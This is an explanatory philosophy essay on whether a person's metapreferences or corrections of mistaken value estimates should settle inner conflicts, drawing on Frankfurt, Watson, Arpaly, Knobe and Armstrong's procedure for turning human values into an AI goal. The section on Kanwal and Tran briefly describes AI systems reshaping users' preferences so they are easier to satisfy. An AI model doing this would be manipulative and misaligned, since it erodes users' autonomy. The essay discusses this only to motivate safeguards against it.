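# Metapreferences and mistakes about one's own values

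## What is the disagreement about?

People often have wants that conflict, such as saving money and spending it, or finishing a degree and being free of it, and they need some way to decide which want should guide them. One way is to consult a metapreference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes they didn't has a metapreference against the craving. Another way is to suppose that the person has misjudged what they care about, so that one of the conflicting wants is based on an error. These two methods can lead to opposite advice.

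Ana is a student. She says she wants to be a surgeon, she avoids her studies, and she wishes she wanted to study more.

A friend who goes by metapreferences will side with Ana's wish, because she has said which of her two conflicting wants she would rather have. This friend will treat the avoidance as an obstacle and suggest ways around it, such as a study group or an evening without the phone. A friend who suspects she is mistaken about her values will ask where the aim came from. Perhaps her family has talked of her as a future surgeon since she was small, and she adopted the aim without ever caring much about the work. In that case the avoidance is some of the best evidence she has about herself, and the evening without the phone only helps her further into a career she does not value.

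### Ana's case in exact terms

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, and it shows in choice, speech or feeling. Ana's speech and choices show different preferences. She says she prefers surgery to other careers, but on most evenings she chooses almost anything over studying anatomy.

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake. Ana might value healing people, skilled work with her hands, or her father's good opinion, and any of these could lead her to say she wants to be a surgeon. Everything else here depends on whether there is a fact about which of them she values, and whether she could be wrong about it.

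Her wish that she wanted to study more is a metapreference, which philosophers also call a second-order or higher-order desire. She would rather have a keen student's preferences than the ones she has. If she thought it over and still approved of wanting to study, she would be endorsing that desire.

Ana also believes that she values surgery. This belief is a value estimate, which is a person's current view of what they value. The ground truth is the fact, if there is one, that makes the estimate correct or mistaken.

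The metapreference view is that a person's metapreferences should settle the conflicts among their preferences. The mistake view is that most apparent conflicts among a person's values come from wrong value estimates. If Ana does value surgery, her two friends will probably both tell her to go back to studying. If she does not, they will disagree, because her metapreference depends on her value estimate. She wishes she wanted to study because she believes that she values surgery. If that belief is wrong, the wish rests on the same error, so treating it as independent support for surgery would count one belief twice.

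Some metapreferences have other sources. Ana might wish she wanted to study because she would like to be someone who finishes what she starts, and she could still wish this after discovering that surgery doesn't interest her. A useful question about any metapreference is therefore whether the person would keep it after correcting their beliefs about what they value.

### Wentworth's comment

The mistake view in this form comes from John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory. In his January 2025 post "What Is the Alignment Problem?", he asked what an AI aligned with human values would be aligned to, and so had to explain what a person's values are. In his account, what people say they want and what they choose are useful proxies for their values, but not the values themselves.

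One reader replied that Wentworth's picture of the human mind was too simple and left out value extrapolation, which means working out what a person's values would develop into. The reader also described this omission as a failure to identify people's relevant metapreferences, but added that probably nobody knows their own metapreferences fully and explicitly, and that in some people, perhaps many, they may not be well defined.

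Wentworth agreed that metapreferences matter but thought they get far more attention than they deserve. He had made the same complaint in the post about the problem of combining different people's values, where he thought the excess was much worse. When people notice that they are not fully consistent and look for the right way to resolve the inconsistency, metapreferences are one of the first answers to come to mind. He allowed that this answer is sometimes correct but regarded it as "more of a last-line fallback for extreme cases".

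He claimed that a person who finds an inconsistency should usually suspect their own value estimates. In his view, people get these "frequently and egregiously wrong", and the errors account for most of the inconsistency they perceive. His evidence was the familiar experience of "I thought I wanted X, but in hindsight I didn't". Instead of asking which preference a person would prefer to have, he asked what it means to be wrong about one's own values and what the ground truth is.

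Another reader answered that metapreferences get too little attention, partly because people's most central values, such as friendship and love, are still taking shape while people pursue them. The same reader fairly described Wentworth's pair of questions as a good pointer but extremely broad. Wentworth's comment is a few sentences long and moves quickly from an observation about human error to a ranking of research questions.

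### Three claims that can come apart

According to the comment, people are often wrong about their values, and these errors cause most apparent inconsistency, so the question of ground truth comes first. A reader could accept any one of these three claims and doubt the others.

The claim that people are often wrong about their own values is the easiest to believe, because nearly everyone can give an example of the hindsight Wentworth describes. But these examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because each has several possible explanations. Suppose Ana leaves medicine at thirty and says that she thought she wanted to be a surgeon but in hindsight did not. She may have been wrong about her values all along. She may have valued surgery at twenty and later stopped. Or she may have been right about her values and wrong about the job. Perhaps she wanted to get to know patients over a long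 time, imagined that surgeons do, and learned on the wards that most do not. Only the first explanation involves a mistake about her values. Wentworth's evidence shows that people revise what they say they want, but a further argument is needed to show that the revision corrects a mistake about their values.

Wentworth claims that such mistakes explain most of people's inconsistency, but he gives no count. Suppose Ana keeps a diary of a hundred occasions on which her values seemed to conflict. Someone who knew the ground truth could replace each wrong value estimate with the right one and see which conflicts disappeared. Wentworth is right about Ana if more than fifty do. No one can do this without already knowing what the ground truth is, so checking the claim requires first answering the question he uses it to motivate.

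He recognized a similar difficulty elsewhere in the discussion, where he predicted that discovering one never really valued something is more typical than ceasing to value it. He granted that this prediction is hard to check, since most people do not carefully track the difference and asking them would probably not measure it, but he held that it was testable in principle.

The claim about frequency does not follow from the claim that people are often wrong, because errors can be common without causing conflict. If Ana had had better study habits, she might have worked contentedly towards a career she did not value. Her speech, choices and metapreference would all have agreed, and all would have rested on the same false belief. Conflicts can also arise when nobody has made an error. A surgeon who values both her operating list and bedtime with her children has to give up some of one for the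 other, and she may be right that she values both.

A reader of the same post raised another kind of conflict, in which people estimate their values correctly but act against them. The reader's example was a person who stays in bed groaning after the alarm, even though they will probably miss the train and have to walk to work in the cold rain. The reader bet that this person, if asked, would say that staying in bed doesn't accord with their values. Wentworth agreed that people sometimes act in ways that are obviously out of line with their values, even at the time, and he tentatively gave up his earlier assumption that value estimates directly drive moment-to-moment decisions.

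That concession raises a difficulty for the mistake view. Ana's avoidance could be like the lie-in: she values surgery, knows that she does, and still does not open the book. Correcting her value estimate would change nothing, because the estimate is already correct. A defender of the mistake view could reply that this is a clash between a value and a passing desire, and that the claim concerned only clashes among values. That reply preserves the claim by narrowing it, and it fits poorly with Wentworth's own usage. He counts even the relief of an itchy nose as a value, though perhaps not a very important one, and a warm bed qualifies at least as well. A different reader took the lie-in to be a conflict between real values, which the person would like to see resolved in the way they endorse. On that reading, the sleeper has made no mistake, and the better outcome is the one they endorse.

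Part of the conclusion that the question of ground truth comes first holds even if the claim about frequency fails. Ana's friends cannot tell whether she is mistaken about her values until they have some idea of what would make her mistaken. This also applies to the friend who goes by metapreferences, since Ana's wish depends on her value estimate. They would need to settle this question even if only one conflict in ten came from a mistake. However, treating metapreferences as a last resort does depend on the frequency. If wrong estimates account for only a third of people's conflicts, the other two thirds need some other method, and metapreferences are an obvious candidate.

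Asking for the ground truth also carries a risk, which Wentworth's post illustrates with a story about hens. A farmer wants his newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. His goal makes sense because hens do form an order, at least approximately: if hen A pecks hen B and B pecks hen C, then A pecks C and C does not peck back. If the pecking went in circles, there would be no third place for the new hen. The farmer's goal therefore presupposes a fact about hens that could have been false.

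Talk of what Ana really values likewise presupposes a fact about Ana. Something in her must be orderly enough, and distinct enough from what she says and does, to make her estimate of her values true or false. The order can be approximate, just as a flock with a few exceptions to its pecking order still has one. Wentworth proposes a model in which the brain infers values from feelings of reward. He accepts that if this model does not hold at least approximately for humans, it probably makes no sense to talk about a person's values, or at least about anything much like what he means by the word. In that case, the values that Ana's friend suspects she is mistaken about would not exist.

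### Misjudging a value and having a bad one

Saying that someone is wrong about what they value is different from saying that they are wrong to value it. The first criticizes the person's belief about their values, and whether the criticism is right depends on facts about that person. The second criticizes the value itself, based on some view of what is worth caring about.

Suppose Ana is drawn to surgery by its prestige. If she knows this, her value estimate is correct, however shallow her sister may find the motive. If she believes she is in it to heal people, her estimate is false. It would be just as false if she had overlooked an admirable value, as when someone discovers they are kinder than they thought. Wentworth's claim concerns only the accuracy of such beliefs. Someone could agree with it completely and still think that many people who understand their own values perfectly care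 about the wrong things.

The two criticisms are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. "You don't really want that" can be a guess about Ana's psychology or a polite way of telling her that she shouldn't want it. When she talks of leaving medicine, her family may say it without knowing which they mean. A friend who suspects a mistake has to be careful, because it is tempting to treat whatever one disapproves of in another person as an error about their true values.

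Metapreferences have a role when someone is right about what she values but wishes she valued something else, and not when she is mistaken about what she values. Ana, for example, may know that she cares about prestige and wish that she did not. Her belief about herself is accurate, so correcting her value estimate cannot end the conflict, and her wish is a judgement on the value itself. Wentworth allowed that metapreferences are the right answer in extreme cases but did not describe one. Ana's may be such a case, though it is not very extreme.

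## What are metapreferences, and how would they settle an inner conflict?

In his 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Harry Frankfurt based his account of what makes someone a person on second-order desires, such as Ana's wish that she cared less about prestige. He contrasted them with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something.

People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. The smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes is different, because she wants to act on her desire to abstain. Frankfurt called this kind of desire, wanting a particular desire to move one to act, a second-order volition. He thought only a creature with second-order volitions is a person, and he called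 a creature without them a wanton.

Ana's wish that she wanted to study is a second-order volition because she wants that desire to make her study. Feeling keen on anatomy while she watched television would not satisfy her.

Frankfurt used addicts to show what second-order volitions add. An unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt held, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. A willing addict has the same craving but is delighted with it, and would try to renew it if it began to fade.

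Both men take the drug, and their cravings may be equally strong. They differ only in their second-order volitions. This example best supports the metapreference view. A helper who went by the strength of the unwilling addict's desires would bring him the drug, while one who went by his metapreferences would help him stop. The second helper relies on the addict's own judgment, not on a theory about whether drugs are bad for people, and so would leave the willing addict alone. Frankfurt was explaining free will, though, not advising helpers. Critics also ask why a desire should gain authority from being about another desire.

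### Rankings of rankings

Frankfurt wrote about desires one at a time. In "Preference Among Preferences" (1974), the philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey showed how the theory of ordinary preferences could also cover preferences about preferences. In his theory, people rank propositions, which are statements that could be true or false, by how much they would like them to be true. "Ana studies tonight" is a proposition, and so is "Ana prefers studying to watching television". She can rank either against its opposite, so she may prefer watching television to studying and also prefer that she preferred studying. This isn't a contradiction, because the first preference is about how she spends her evening and the second is about her tastes.

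The economist Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that a single preference ranking could not describe a person's choices, interests and welfare all at once, though economists had usually used one that way. He proposed several rankings for each person, together with a ranking of those rankings, which he called a meta-ranking. He was mainly interested in morality. People might put the ranking they think most moral at the top of their meta-ranking while their choices follow another.

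Ana can use the same device for her evenings. Suppose she can study, see friends or watch television. There are six possible orders, and three of them matter to her:

- the order her choices show: television, friends, study
- a keen student's order: study, friends, television
- a sociable student's order: friends, study, television

She ranks the keen student's order of preferences highest, the sociable student's next and her present order last. A friend learns more from this ranking than from her wish that she wanted to study. If she can't become keen on studying, she would settle for the sociable student's order, so the friend should first try to cut down her television watching, not her socializing.

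A meta-ranking can be incomplete, and Ana may have no view about the other three orders. It also doesn't record how strong her preferences are, so a faint wish to be a keen student would produce the same meta-ranking as a desperate one. Weighing that wish against her dislike of studying requires numbers for the strength of each.

### Armstrong's procedure

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to use numbers to combine one person's conflicting preferences into a single ranking that an AI system could use as its goal.

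Stuart Armstrong explained his starting point in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He had co-written a proof that nobody can work out a person's preferences from behaviour alone. If Ana watches television, she may prefer television and be choosing sensibly, or she may prefer studying and be choosing badly. An observer can't tell which without assuming something about how rational she is. Armstrong chose to assume that people's preferences lie in their mental models, where they label the situations they imagine as good or bad.

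He set out a procedure in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) and revised it in a research agenda the following year. He wanted the result to be "adequate" rather than elegant. An adequate result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value or metapreference must strongly influence it unless the person's other values point strongly the other way. He thought elegant systems fail by leaving things out. For example, a theory on which only pleasure counts is complete and tidy, but it ignores most of what people care about.

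In the 2019 version, the procedure begins by collecting partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, with the rest of the world as background. Armstrong's example was someone going to a film who would prefer to go with a person they like. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting this preference.

Asking people is the obvious way to find their partial preferences, but a question can create a preference they didn't have before. Someone who has never thought about liposuction may oppose it after hearing that lazy people use it to cheat, and accept it after hearing that efficient people use it to save effort. Armstrong therefore wanted short hypothetical questions that do little to influence the answer.

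Each value then gets a weight from 0 to 100 for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong's running example was someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. This person sometimes gives in and eats bacon, but feels sad about gaining weight and makes plans to avoid temptation. Both values therefore have a weight above zero.

A value can also count for or against a goal or another value, which Armstrong recorded as an endorsement between −1 and 1. For example, someone who thinks short-term wants matter less has a value that gives an endorsement of −1 to the liking for bacon. Endorsements of other values are metapreferences in numerical form. A negative endorsement can shrink a goal's weight to zero but cannot turn the goal into its opposite, because not wanting to care about one's body weight is different from wanting to be fat.

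The basic formula multiplies these numbers and adds up the results:

Θ = Σ w(v) × θ(v, R) × R

Here R is a score for how far the person meets some goal, such as 1 for always eating bacon and 0 for never eating it. The weight of a value v is w(v), and θ(v, R) is the endorsement that v gives to the goal. The sum over every value and goal gives one overall score for any way the person's life might go.

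Metapreferences change the weights of values before the final sum. When one value endorses or opposes another, the second value's weight rises or falls by the first value's weight multiplied by the strength of the endorsement or opposition. If the adjusted weight would be negative, it is set to zero.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, Ana's avoidance of studying weighs 3 and surgery weighs 2, so avoidance wins. But she also wishes she wanted to study. This wish weighs 2 and has an endorsement of 1 for surgery, so it adds 2 to surgery's weight. Surgery now weighs 4 and wins.

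Avoidance keeps its weight of 3 in the final sum even after it loses, so a plan that leaves Ana some free evenings can beat one that leaves her none. For example, studying on some evenings might achieve seven tenths of her aim of surgery and keep half of her free time.

| Plan | Surgery achieved | Free time kept | Score without the wish | Score with the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study every evening | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
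| Study some evenings | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Never study | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Never studying is narrowly the best plan without the wish, but studying on some evenings is the best plan with it. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that adding preferences together overcomes most contradictions, because very few human preferences are exactly opposed.

In an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he had used a cruder rule: higher-order preferences override all lower ones, so even the faintest wish to study would defeat any amount of reluctance. He already suspected this was too strong, since a desire to stop procrastinating is good, but not if it reduces imagination too much. He did not yet know how to weigh the preferences against each other. With weights, Ana's wish must weigh at least 1 to close the gap with avoidance.

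The outcome can also depend on details of the method that have nothing to do with Ana. Values can endorse one another in a circle, so the 2018 post put them in order, let each one affect only those after it, and averaged the results over every possible order. Ana's wish comes before surgery in half of the orders, so on average it would add 1 instead of 2, and surgery would tie with avoidance. The 2019 agenda put metapreferences in levels, with each one referring only to those below it, which would let her wish count in full. Armstrong knew there were many ways to carry out the procedure and hoped the choice would not matter much. He may be right when it comes to avoiding disasters, which was his main concern, but the choice decides the outcome in a conflict as close as Ana's.

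He later found a fault in simply adding weighted preferences. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* describes a case where this gives two outcomes the same total, although the only direct comparison between them ranks one above the other.

### Where mistakes enter the procedure

Armstrong's procedure also allows for the kind of error Wentworth had in mind. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* discusses people who think they want something and find, once they have it, that they don't. Few people, for example, want to be slim for its own sake. They expect it to make them healthier, happier or more admired. If it doesn't, their desire to be slim should count for less, while their desire for those other things should count as much as before.

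To allow for this, Armstrong replaced a value's present weight with a forecast:

W(v) = E[ ∫ γᵗ w(v, t) dt ÷ ∫ γᵗ dt ]

This is the average weight the person would give to v at future times t, with nearer times counting for more. He suggested a γ of 0.999 per day, so a weight two years away counts about half as much as today's. E is an average over only those possible futures in which the person has formed a view about v and the AI has not manipulated them into it.

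Suppose the forecast is that Ana would find surgery hollow once she was doing it, and would love a job in which she got to know her patients. Surgery's weight might drop from 2 to 0.5. Her wish could then raise it only to 2.5, which is less than 3, and the wish would probably lose weight too if it came from her belief that she valued surgery. A defender of the metapreference view can therefore accept much of what Wentworth says about error, correct the errors first, and use metapreferences to settle whatever conflict is left.

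The forecast is the least finished part of the procedure. Armstrong called defining the permitted futures vitally important but left it for later work. The forecast also doesn't reliably distinguish correcting a mistake about one's values from giving up on something one values. In one of Armstrong's examples, a person thinks of themselves as disciplined and is committed to slimming. If the AI can predict that slimming will be painful and that the person will give up and learn to accept their foibles, it gives the desire to slim a low weight now. Similarly, a prediction that Ana will drop out and come to accept it would lower the weight given to surgery, even if she valued surgery all along.

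Armstrong's procedure removes preferences that rest on false beliefs but keeps preferences that are merely bad. He accepted that a selfish or bigoted person would get a selfish or bigoted result. A commenter on *A theory of human values* worried that a scheme like this would lock in people's values before anyone understood how to reason well about such questions.

### Wanting to be consistent

Anyone who tries to resolve a person's inner conflicts seems to assume that people should be consistent. Armstrong argued that the wish to be consistent is itself a metapreference, which people can hold strongly, weakly or only about some parts of their lives.

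Armstrong's argument started from a standard warning about circular preferences. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of money on taxis. But he pointed out that the same journeys make sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes spending weekends in San Jose. The preferences are no longer inconsistent once they include the time of the week.

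People can explain away many other inconsistencies by adding a time, a mood or some other condition, so they can't decide which preferences to change by consistency alone. Armstrong's answer was to consult their metapreferences. His own favourite film depended on his mood. He wanted more control over his moods and would gladly have lost the worst ones, but he did not want to stop having moods. Having a single favourite film for all occasions would make him more consistent but give him less of what he wanted. He concluded that metapreferences also determine which preferences count as errors. If he is right, that would undercut Wentworth's contrast.

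*Learning (meta-)preferences* describes a person who wants to follow a rule of consistency and also wants an exception to it. The rule is that a choice between two options should not depend on a third option that isn't chosen. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would prefer not to choose like that. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, breaks the same rule. If someone removed the largest slice, hers would become the largest, and she would take a smaller one. She sees no reason to change, and in Armstrong's terms she has a third-order preference that lets her manners override her metapreference for the rule.

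Ana might likewise want to settle her conflict about anatomy and be happy to leave other conflicts unresolved. Perhaps she wants a demanding life on Mondays and a quiet one on Sundays. If she doesn't mind the difference, Armstrong's view gives her no reason to get rid of it.

He used similar reasoning against aiming for reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has refined their preferences and metapreferences until all of them agree. He told the Future of Life Institute that this state is easy to reach for someone who has very simple preferences or cares about very little. Pushing people towards it risks losing things they value, and he thought this risk outweighed the gain in simplicity. Someone who cares a lot about having tidy principles would still get a tidier result, because that metapreference has a weight too.

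The procedure cannot satisfy one common metapreference. If a machine told them what they really wanted, many people would insist on principle that they wanted something else. Armstrong was not sure this was much of a problem. If Ana would object equally to every answer, her objection gives no reason to choose one over another. If she would object to some more than others, the procedure can weigh that along with her other preferences.

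### Limits on changing what people want

In Armstrong's procedure, metapreferences help determine an AI system's goal. Kanwal and Tran's workshop paper *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses them to restrict how a system may pursue its goal. The paper takes the term "meta-preferences" from a 2022 paper that Armstrong co-wrote. Kanwal and Tran were concerned that AI systems change what people want, as when a weekend of video recommendations turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. A system that has to satisfy people's preferences could therefore do so by giving them preferences that are easier to satisfy.

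In this proposal, the system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period of interaction, though it can only estimate that well-being. Metapreferences limit what the system may do to the person along the way, and it may not break those limits even to increase estimated well-being.

Suppose Ana uses an app that can use reminders, streaks and praise to make her want to study. One limit on its influence caps how far her preferences can differ from what they would have been under some baseline, such as lessons with a human tutor, both at any one time and in total over the whole period. Another limit is that Ana, looking back at the end, should not think that some readily available alternative would have been better. This second limit would be easy to satisfy on its own, because the app will have shaped the preferences she judges it by. If it had made her love anatomy, she would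 probably approve of what it did. The limit on influence makes it harder for the app to win her approval this way.

Kanwal and Tran proposed three more limits. First, the app should not cause too much conflict between Ana's momentary wants and her longer-term goals and values. Second, it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them. In earlier research, they had found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. Third, when the app is unsure what Ana wants, it should keep her options open instead of pushing her further towards one career.

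These five limits are metapreferences in a looser sense than Frankfurt's, because they come from researchers and apply to everyone, whereas Ana's wish that she wanted to study is her own. Kanwal and Tran say that theirs is only one possible set. The limits could even conflict with a person's own metapreferences. The week before an exam, for example, Ana might want the app to change her as much and as fast as it can. The proposal is untested, and it leaves open how to measure a person's preferences, which baseline to use and how strict the limits should be.

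Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person's preferences are already leading them somewhere harmful, as in addiction. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would be grateful for a system that greatly changed his desires, while the willing addict would hate it. A limit on influence with that baseline would treat both men the same way.

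## Why should a metapreference have the last word?

Ana wishes she wanted to study, but she also dreads studying. Both attitudes are hers, so the metapreference view needs a reason for letting the wish overrule the dread. The reason looks obvious in the case of Frankfurt's two addicts, perhaps only because most people already think addiction is bad.

### One more desire

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, thought that Frankfurt had given no reason why a second-order volition should have the last word. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so bringing it into a conflict adds one more competing desire without giving any of them special standing. Frankfurt used "wanton" for someone who does not care which desire moves him to act, and Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires. Suppose Ana wishes she were keener on her studies and also wishes she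 were more easygoing about them, and doesn't care which wish wins. If she needs a third-order desire to choose between them, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

Frankfurt had seen this difficulty in 1971. He wrote that only common sense and perhaps fatigue keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he denied that they stop arbitrarily. He argued that when someone commits decisively to a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this reply failed either way. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider the next order, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it is something more, the commitment gives the desire its authority, and people can commit themselves to a course of action without consulting their second-order desires.

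Watson thinks people usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. Ana wants her desire to study to win because she judges that becoming a surgeon is worthwhile, so her metapreference is a by-product of that judgement. Watson used the example of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She places no value at all on drowning the child, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh, because the urge arose independently of her judgement about what is good. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life.

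Someone could doubt these judgements too. Watson answered that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of their other values, and can't step outside all of them at once. That explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere, but not why it should stop in the right place. Still, a friend can ask Ana why surgery is worthwhile and assess her answer, whereas a bare wish to want something comes with no reasons to assess.

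Gilbert Harman criticized Frankfurt on different grounds in "Desired Desires" (1993). He held that intentions refer to themselves, so that intending to open a book means intending that this very intention will lead to opening it. If so, anyone who acts intentionally has a second-order volition, including a small child who means to grab a biscuit. Second-order volitions would then be too common to show which desires a person stands behind. Frankfurt could reply that he meant a separate desire, formed by reflecting on the first. But then the reflection would matter more than the order of the desire, and he would need to explain why reflection deserves authority.

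### Frankfurt's later replies

Frankfurt answered Watson in 1987 with a comparison to arithmetic, which Peeters (2016) sets out, along with a later reply, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Someone who has added up a column of figures could always check the total again, but it is sensible to stop if the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person can stop consulting higher-order desires when no conflict or doubt remains. Frankfurt called such a person wholehearted.

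The comparison gives a reason for stopping, but it fits Wentworth's view better than Frankfurt's. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it, and getting the same total twice is evidence that it is correct. If Ana's endorsement is like a second attempt at the sum, it is evidence of what she values, but it could repeat an error from the first attempt. Frankfurt, however, held that a person's decision makes a desire fully their own, which leaves no separate fact for the person to get wrong.

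By 1992 he accepted that this account of decision had not ended the series, because we can ask of any deliberate act of approval whether the person endorses that act too. He therefore proposed that identifying with a desire requires only satisfaction, not an act. He defined satisfaction as having no inclination to change one's mental condition.

This stops the regress, because there is no act of approval left to question. But it also counts some people as satisfied who shouldn't be. Peeters reports an objection from the philosopher David Velleman that people may have no inclination to change because they are depressed. In her third year Ana might be too worn out to mind what she wants, and on this account she would identify with whatever desires she had left. *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, by the philosopher James Stacey Taylor, traces the failure to the account's reliance on people's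 attitudes towards their own desires. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic and argues that critics often miss Frankfurt's aim of keeping people from being passive in how they care about things. But that aim makes the depressed student a worse problem for him, since she is extremely passive.

Velleman also doubted that disowning a desire is healthy. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father. He acknowledged the love and repressed the hatred, but the two continued to conflict. Velleman thought the effort to disown the hatred had made the patient ill. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas people can disown a desire they are fully aware of. The reply is fair, but disowning a desire can still stop a person from learning anything from it. If Ana treats her reluctance to study as something foreign to her, she will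 try to get rid of it without asking what is causing it.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, from lectures given in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) approached the matter through caring. A person may idly want to flick away a crumb, and be willing to act on that desire, but not mind if the desire disappeared. To care about something is also to want to go on wanting it. Frankfurt said that people deciding what to care about have to begin with what they already care about, and he called the question of what that is "straightforwardly factual". They can't choose everything they care about. Parents, for example, don't decide to love their children and couldn't stop by deciding to. He accepted that people can be mistaken about what they have reason to do, but he thought the reality that their judgements have to match lies within them, though outside their voluntary control.

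This answer ends the series at a fact about the person, so Watson's objection doesn't apply. It also brings Frankfurt surprisingly close to the mistake view. If Ana can't help caring about getting to know her patients, and can't make herself care about operating on them, then wishing she cared about operating doesn't settle anything. Caring still involves a metapreference in his account, because it includes wanting to keep the desire, but having a metapreference no longer lets Ana decide what she cares about.

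### Huckleberry Finn and the chemistry student

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Then he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, finds he can't go through with it, and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

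The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discussed this episode in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Huck has spent a long time on a raft with Jim, listening to his hopes and fears, and has come to see him as a person much like himself, but his beliefs about property have not changed to match. Arpaly concluded that Huck's reluctance responds to the same facts that make betraying Jim wrong, even though he can't state them. She thought he deserves credit for doing the right thing, which she did not attribute to luck or squeamishness.

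A helper who followed Huck's metapreferences would have helped him find the nerve to hand Jim over. Watson's account is little better, since under Huck's considered principles, as far as he has any, he should still hand Jim over.

A defender of metapreferences can reply that the view was never meant to make people good, as Armstrong admitted of his own procedure. The helper was trying to find out what Huck wants, not what is right. This reply has some force, since Huck's conscience may be a poor guide to morality and still a fair guide to his values. But the case does show that a desire can be more intelligent than the person's opinion of it, and Arpaly gave an earlier example in which morality plays no part.

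"On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000) describes an imagined student, Emily, who has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she becomes restless and sad and finds it hard to work. The programme is wrong for her, given her other beliefs and desires, and her feelings respond to that, but she can't see the connection. One day she quits on impulse, calling herself lazy and irrational, and feels a relief she can't explain. Years later, happy in other work, she understands why she had been miserable.

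Emily's metapreference was to want to do chemistry, and it was a worse guide to her interests than the mood that conflicted with it. She could have removed the conflict by changing the metapreference. *It's Easy Being Free* makes this point against theories like Frankfurt's, arguing that a person whose orders of desire conflict can revise the higher one to fit the lower one. This may even be more rational than revising the lower one, because second-order volitions are arguably more responsive to reasons. That responsiveness usually counts in their favour, but it also makes them easier to change when they are wrong.

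Arpaly stipulates that the programme doesn't suit Emily. Actual doctoral students don't have that information about themselves, and many who feel restless and sad would regret leaving. Emily's case shows that a mood can be a better guide than what a person endorses, but it doesn't show that this is usually so.

Examples on both sides have another weakness, which the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe pointed out in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024). In his first case, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In the second, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could get over it, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. According to Knobe, people tend to see this aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it. The research he summarized suggests that people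 assume a person's deepest self is drawn towards what is good, so they place whichever desire they think is bad outside it.

Knobe argued that a fair test of endorsement needs a case where the observer has no opinion about which desire is better. In his third version of the case, Sandra is a student torn between two subjects. She stays up at night reading about subject A and filling her journal with questions about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should give it up for subject B. Knobe reports that most people who consider cases like this see the desire she endorses as *less* a part of her true self.

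These findings are about what people say when they judge someone else, and most people could be wrong about what Sandra values. Knobe also did not claim that the unreflective desire is the right one to follow. But Frankfurt's example of the addicts relies partly on intuition, and if Knobe is right, that intuition comes from what people think of drugs. Some of the sympathy for Huck probably comes from a similar source. Emily and the third Sandra are therefore better tests, and the metapreference does badly in both.

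### Ignorant, confident and borrowed metapreferences

In a comment, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI safety, worried that Armstrong's procedure would lock in people's values. He would have worried less if the procedure were only for people like the philosopher William MacAskill, but he thought a lot of people have "seemingly terrible" metapreferences and that locking in their values would make their errors permanent.

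Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the metapreferences. He also acknowledged a problem with metapreferences that are ignorant yet confident, and said he was working on it.

Armstrong's reply concedes a good deal, because giving terrible metapreferences less weight requires someone to judge which ones are terrible. The procedure can base that judgment on the person's other metapreferences, but someone with thoroughly bad metapreferences may have none that count against the terrible ones. If Armstrong or a machine makes the judgment instead, the person's own metapreferences are no longer the final standard.

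Confidence makes this harder, because the weights in the procedure measure how strongly a person holds a value, not how much they know. Suppose a man was taught that doubt is a sin and wishes he never felt curious about other beliefs. If his curiosity has a weight of 3 and the wish has a weight of 5, with an endorsement of −1 for curiosity, the wish reduces the weight of curiosity to zero. A forecast of what he would come to value might correct this, but only if it covered futures in which he looks into the question, which is what he most wants to avoid.

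Wei Dai also asked about people whose metapreferences are good. Suppose MacAskill wants to find out what he values by doing philosophy. It seems a machine could not carry out this wish without learning to do philosophy itself. Armstrong suggested that it could run a simulation of MacAskill until he was content with his method. But Armstrong admitted that his procedure would more probably produce something that MacAskill could see the point of but would find ad hoc in places. A metapreference of this kind is a preference for an inquiry whose result is still open, so it can't determine which of two conflicting preferences should win today.

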